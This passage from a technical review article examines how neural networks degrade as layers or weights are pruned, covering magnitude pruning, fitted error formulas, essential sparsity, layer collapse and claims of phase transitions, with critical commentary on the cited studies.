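Without layer 17, the model still answers 72% of the science questions correctly. This suggests the layer is not a bottleneck, since removing a bottleneck should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. On PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, removing layer 17 does no more harm than removing layer 19. Removing layer 18 or 19 alone does little harm, but removing both does much more. On ARC-Challenge, removing both lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate losses, unless the intact model scored almost 99%. Such a positive interaction is expected when two parts can substitute for each other, or when each removal uses up some of a shared margin.

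The margin favours the second explanation. As layers were removed, it shrank steadily at the output of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and accuracy collapsed when it reached zero. The toy network with a hundred contributors and a fixed rival behaves the same way. There, a gradual loss doesn't affect accuracy until the right answer no longer leads. The match isn't exact, because $DM$ averages over questions. If six questions in ten have a margin of +1 and four have −4, the average is −1 but the model still gets 60% right. The spread of margins across questions, which an average doesn't show, would indicate how sharp the collapse should be.

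## Removing ever larger shares of the weights

Each layer or expert contains millions of weights, so removing whole layers or experts produces a curve with few points and large steps. Engineers can also prune individual weights, which produces a much finer curve that runs from the first few weights removed to almost the last. On most of these finer curves, performance stays level for a long stretch, starts to fall and then collapses.

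### Which weights go, and when

The most common method is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. One-shot pruning removes the whole share at once, while gradual pruning removes a little, retrains the network and repeats. Retraining can continue from the current weights (fine-tuning) or start by resetting the surviving weights to their values from early in training (rewinding). Pruning can also follow a schedule within a single training run, as in *The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021), where translation models lost up to 98% of their weights by the end.

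A rough calculation shows why magnitude pruning does little harm at first. At the end of training, the loss is near a minimum. If $h_i$ is the curvature of the loss along weight $w_i$, and we ignore interactions between weights, removing a set of weights raises the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac12\sum_{i\ \text{removed}} h_i\,w_i^2$$

The table gives the removed weights' share of the total sum of squares, assuming that all the curvatures are equal and the weights are normally distributed around zero.

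| Weights removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| Smallest first | 1.5% | 7% | 22% | 56% | 86% |

Removing the smallest weights first makes the curve start flat and bend later, even though the network has no bottleneck, because the smallest half of the weights accounts for only 7% of the total. *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network* (2023) argues that the size of the weights and the sharpness of the loss set the limit for one-shot pruning, but it leaves the limit for repeated pruning open.

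In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) compared random and magnitude pruning in BERT, an early transformer. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained 30 copies of each model, intact and pruned, and took the majority answer from each set. The table shows how often the pruned copies' majority answer differed from that of the intact copies.

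| Weights removed from BERT | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, in stages with fine-tuning | 3% | 6% | 12% | 16% | 66% |
| Smallest, all at once before fine-tuning | 5% | 12% | 27% | 35% | 66% |
| Random, in stages with fine-tuning | 4% | 11% | 17% | 66% | 66% |
| Random, all at once before fine-tuning | 8% | 26% | 32% | 66% | 66% |

If there are three possible answers, a model that always gives the same one would disagree with an accurate model about two thirds of the time, so 66% disagreement probably means total collapse. With 70% of the weights removed, random removal in stages changed fewer answers than removing the smallest weights all at once. Retraining can therefore make up for a poor choice of weights, but only up to a point, because at 90% the models had collapsed under random removal, whether in stages or all at once.

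More elaborate rankings use gradients or the size of the activations each weight multiplies. *Selection Plateau and a Sparsity-Dependent Hierarchy of Pruning Features* (2026) reports that such methods usually score within one or two percentage points of one another on standard benchmarks.

### A formula for the error of a pruned network

In *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* (2020), Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues fitted one formula to the whole curve for residual image networks. They repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, rewound the rest to the tenth pass through the data and retrained. It takes about 18 rounds to remove 98% of the weights this way. If $d$ is the density, the share of weights that remain, the predicted error is

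$$\hat\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0\left[\frac{d^2+p^2(\epsilon_\uparrow/\epsilon_0)^{2/\gamma}}{d^2+p^2}\right]^{\gamma/2}$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the intact network's error, $\epsilon_\uparrow$ is the error at which the curve levels off again, $p$ is roughly the density where this happens, and $\gamma$ is the steepness in between. At high density the bracket is close to 1, so the error stays near $\epsilon_0$. At intermediate densities, the error roughly follows the power law $\epsilon_\uparrow(p/d)^\gamma$. Well below $p$, the error approaches $\epsilon_\uparrow$.

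This curve looks like a slope or a cliff depending on the horizontal axis. The following values use the invented settings $\epsilon_0=6\%$, $\epsilon_\uparrow=90\%$, $\gamma=1$ and $p=0.001$.

| Weights removed | 0% | 90% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 6.0% | 6.1% | 10.8% | 18.6% | 40.6% | 63.8% | 89.6% |

Plotted against the share of weights removed, the error stays almost flat until the last hundredth of the axis and then rises steeply. Rosenfeld and colleagues used logarithmic axes, on which the same rise is a long, even slope.

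For more than 4,000 pruned networks trained on CIFAR-10, the formula's relative error averaged under 2%, with a standard deviation under 4%. However, the researchers left out networks that pruning had disconnected and those that did no better than chance. The good fit therefore shows that the networks' error rises predictably before total failure, but not how suddenly that failure comes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that once pruning has begun to increase error, networks with the same value of $l^\phi w^\psi d$ have about the same error. Here $l$ is depth, $w$ is width, $d$ is density, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fitted constants. If $\psi$ were 1, a network twice as wide would reach a given error at half the density. So the share of weights a network can lose depends partly on how oversized it was before pruning.

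Later formulas for language models have the same purpose. *P² Law* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) predicts the loss of pruned and retrained Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models from their original size, their original loss, the share pruned and the number of retraining tokens. *Compression Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) fits a power law to similar quantities and reports that models above 7 billion parameters lose over 40% of their task performance at high compression.

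### What a curve measures after retraining

When researchers remove the least important weights first and retrain the rest, the curve measures how small a network can be and still do the task, not how the original network did it. In the toy sum from the first section, a hundred components each contribute 1 to a total of 100. If we remove one component at a time and let the others adjust, the last two each learn to supply 50, and the last one learns to supply 100. The output stays at 100 until the last removal. The network with a single contributor produces the same curve if we remove its idle components first, so the curve can't distinguish a fully distributed network from one with a bottleneck.

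Rewinding makes this problem worse because it discards the trained solution after every round and trains a new one. Miao and Dobs's network, which relearned to recognise faces without its face filters, could also have arrived at a different solution.

One-shot pruning without retraining does test the original weights, but in the most favourable order, because it leaves the largest until last. A few of those can be critical, like the super weights described above. A model could therefore stay on the plateau after losing a third of its weights and still fail if it lost a single one of the largest.

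### Essential sparsity

In *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for the end of the plateau in pretrained transformers. They removed the smallest weights in one shot, then fine-tuned the remaining weights on each task. They defined essential sparsity as the largest share they could remove before performance fell more than one percentage point below the intact model's. This share was about 30–50% in BERT, three OPT language models and two image models, and performance dropped sharply beyond it.

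Under this definition, any curve that eventually falls by more than a point has an essential sparsity, even a straight line. The evidence for a sharp drop comes from the plots, where the drop was more pronounced in image models than in language models.

The researchers conclude that the turning point depends on the task, not on model size. On a small test of textual inference, BERT reached it at about 60% and OPT-1.3B, with roughly ten times as many parameters, at 40%. Size doesn't explain that difference, and neither can the task, which was the same for both. Training seems to matter, since an image transformer trained without labels tolerated more pruning than one of the same design trained with labels, and had about 14% more weights at zero.

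Jaiswal and colleagues also compared their one-shot selection with the procedure from the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which trains, prunes and resets the network in rounds and takes much more computation. Below 50% sparsity (the share of weights removed), the results did not differ noticeably. They report that the two procedures also kept nearly the same weights, with a cosine similarity above 96%. However, two random selections that each keep 90% of the weights have a similarity of about 90%, and two that each keep 60% have a similarity of about 60%. The agreement is therefore impressive at 40% sparsity but not at 10%.

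Only the chat model Vicuna-7B was tested without fine-tuning, although the abstract describes pruning "without re-training". That test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and Wen and colleagues found that a pruned model can still select answers that it can no longer write.

The 30–50% range comes from small, older models and one method, so it isn't a fixed threshold for current models. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025), a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters kept repeating a few sentences when 70% of its weights were removed, and one simple sentence when 80% were removed. *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression* (2026) still finds that language models deteriorate rapidly beyond a certain sparsity. But combining smaller weight matrices with skipped layers, chosen separately for each token, delayed the drop on language-understanding tests compared with either method alone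 at the same total sparsity.

### Layer collapse

Liu, Praveen and Sheng (2026), in *Breaking the Compression Barrier*, found that two image models collapsed at very different levels of pruning. VGG16, a network without skip connections, collapsed when it had lost about 98% of its individual weights, or about 90% when they removed whole channels. A vision transformer collapsed at about 60% when they removed whole units of its attention and MLP blocks. The collapse point also depended on the pruning method. With a method that adjusts how much it removes from each layer, VGG16 still classified 91.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 99% sparsity and 89.6% at 99.43%. These results contradict the paper's claim that the boundary is an intrinsic property of the model.

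Pruning that ranks the weights of all layers together can remove every weight in one layer while leaving most of the weights in others, a failure called layer collapse. In a network without skip connections, this cuts the only path from input to output, so the network gives the same output for every input.

Wide layers are at particular risk, because common ways of initialising a network give smaller weights to neurons with more inputs. For example, one layer might have a million weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another might have 10,000 with a standard deviation of 0.1, both normally distributed.

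| Remove all weights smaller than | Left in the wide layer | Left in the narrow layer | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 63 | 6,892 | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | Fewer than 1 on average | 6,171 | 99.4% |

The network fails within a tenth of a percentage point of further pruning. If we instead kept 3,000 weights in each layer, the signal could still pass. The pruning method created a bottleneck that the original network didn't have, so we can learn little from this sudden failure about how the original network computed.

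Damage can also be concentrated in a few layers that still have some of their weights. Liu and colleagues compared each layer's activations in a pruned network with those in the intact one. In two neighbouring layers about 56% of the activations had changed sign, slightly more than random signs would produce, while in the next layer only 28% had. To repair collapsed networks, the researchers restored some of the lost weights, mainly in the worst-affected layers, and retrained.

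In the main experiments, the gains over ordinary pruning at the same sparsity were at most 1.49 points for individual weights and 4.77 for channels. The largest gain for channels overall, 6.05 points, came when the researchers used gradients to choose what to remove and curvature to choose what to restore. At 99.43% sparsity, restoring random weights in fixed proportions gave VGG16 an accuracy of 89.66%, and the full method gave 90.09%, so knowing where the damage lay added only 0.43 points.

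### Pruning as a phase transition

In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) interpret the collapse using ideas from statistical physics. They trained a four-layer fully connected network and a five-layer convolutional one on handwritten digits and, separately, on classical Japanese characters. They then removed the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps, fine-tuning after each step. Removing up to 98% of the connections caused minimal loss. The fully connected network collapsed with less than 1% of its connections left when trained on digits, and with about 1.2% left when trained on the characters.

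Physicists describe a phase transition by a control parameter, which they vary, and an order parameter, which measures the behaviour that disappears. In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as density does when ice melts. In a second-order transition it falls continuously to zero, following a power law near the critical point, as a magnet's magnetism does when it nears a critical temperature.

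The control parameter in Pesce and colleagues' account is the share $p$ of connections that remain. The order parameters are accuracy $A$ and prediction entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its answers over the ten classes:

$$PE = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} f_i\ln f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of test images that the network assigns to class $i$. The entropy is $\ln 10$, about 2.3, if it uses every class equally, and 0 if it gives one answer to everything. Near a critical density $p_c$, they propose

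$$A\propto(p-p_c)^{\mu}, \qquad PE\propto(p-p_c)^{\theta}$$

They find that the exponents for accuracy and prediction entropy are qualitatively consistent, and suggest that the networks share a "universality class", meaning that the networks collapse in the same way regardless of their details. This collapse resembles percolation, in which randomly removing links from a large grid suddenly leaves no connected route across it.

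Several kinds of evidence could distinguish a second-order transition from a curve that is merely steep:

- The collapse should sharpen as networks grow. A true transition has a kink only in an infinitely large system, and finite systems round it off over a range that shrinks with size. If we rescale the distance from $p_c$ by the right power of the size, the curves for all sizes should coincide near the critical point.
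- The power law should hold over a wide range of distances from $p_c$, with the same exponents in networks of different sizes.
- Differences between repeated runs should peak near $p_c$, and the peak should become more pronounced in larger networks.

Sharpening alone isn't enough, because the threshold system described earlier also collapses over a narrower range of removal shares as it grows. Its accuracy jumps in the limit, even though the effects of its components simply add.

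The article doesn't provide this evidence. It compares two designs but reports no tests of either at different sizes. A power law with an adjustable $p_c$ can fit many smooth curves over a short range, and noise prevented a reliable estimate of the exponents in one of the four experiments. The accuracy formula also can't hold exactly at the critical point. It gives zero there, but a network that always names the same one of ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula, which has no critical density, can produce an equally dramatic drop in the last hundredth of the weights. The steep collapse that Pesce and colleagues found is compatible with a second-order transition but doesn't establish one.

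They report two further signs of a transition. First, the surviving weights barely changed during most of the pruning, then reorganised strongly near the collapse. Some of this pattern follows from the procedure. Each step removes 0.02% of the original connections, which is 2% of the survivors once only 1% remain. Fine-tuning also has more to correct once the error rises.

The second is that the network's output probabilities were still uneven after accuracy had reached its minimum, which they take as a hint that some information still passes through. But a network that ignores its input and always outputs the same uneven probabilities would score the same.

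Their last experiment is more informative. They took the pruned network and repeatedly swapped the ends of pairs of connections, so that connections from a to b and from c to d became a to d and c to b. Every neuron kept the same number of connections (its degree) but was connected to different neurons. They then trained this network from starting weights taken from the original network's. It learned, though less well than the full network, while a random subset with the same number of connections could not be trained at all.

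The number of connections at each neuron therefore seems to matter more for learning than the exact wiring. One likely reason is that random removal leaves too many neurons with no inputs or no outputs. If each connection has a 1% chance of surviving, a neuron with a hundred inputs has a 37% chance of losing them all. Pruning by magnitude with retraining may instead concentrate the remaining connections on fewer neurons and preserve paths through the network. The experiment tests what a sparse network can learn from the start, so it doesn't show how the dense network computed either.

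Pruning researchers also use the term "phase transition" for changes other than a network's collapse as it loses weights. *A Three-regime Model of Network Pruning*, for example, reports a sharp change in whether noisier, "hotter" training helps or harms later pruning.

### Which answers change

Tropeano and colleagues found that removing half of the weights usually lowered average scores only tolerably, but could still change many individual answers. When they removed the smallest half of BERT's weights in stages, the majority answer changed on 10% of film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. They call inputs whose majority answer changes "pruning identified exemplars". In Zhou and colleagues' single-unit ablations, average scores also changed little despite large losses on particular classes. The examples affected in Tropeano and colleagues' study, however, were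 spread over both common and rare classes.

The researchers stress that pruning lowers accuracy far more on these exemplars than on the data as a whole. Much of that difference arises because the exemplars are defined as examples on which the pruned and intact models disagree. Suppose there are two possible answers and, out of 100 examples, the intact model is right on 90, the pruned model is right on 88, and they disagree on 6. The intact model must then be right on 4 of those 6 and the pruned model on the other 2. A gap of 2 percentage points overall becomes a gap of 33 points on the exemplars, and the same arithmetic applies to any two models that differ in accuracy.

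The affected texts tend to be longer and to contain more difficult words. In BERT's training data, up to 80–100% of the examples that the researchers rank as most influential were also exemplars. The ranking is based on the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the right answer, so examples that the model gets wrong or answers with low confidence rank high. Many of these probably have narrow margins, so a small loss anywhere in the network could change the answer.

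Retraining, or chance differences between training runs, must have caused some of the changed answers, rather than the missing weights. In a BiLSTM, an older recurrent design, the share of exemplars in one dataset fell from 41% to 28% as pruning increased from 20% to 90%. Comparing two groups of 30 intact copies would show how often the majority answers differ when no weights are missing.
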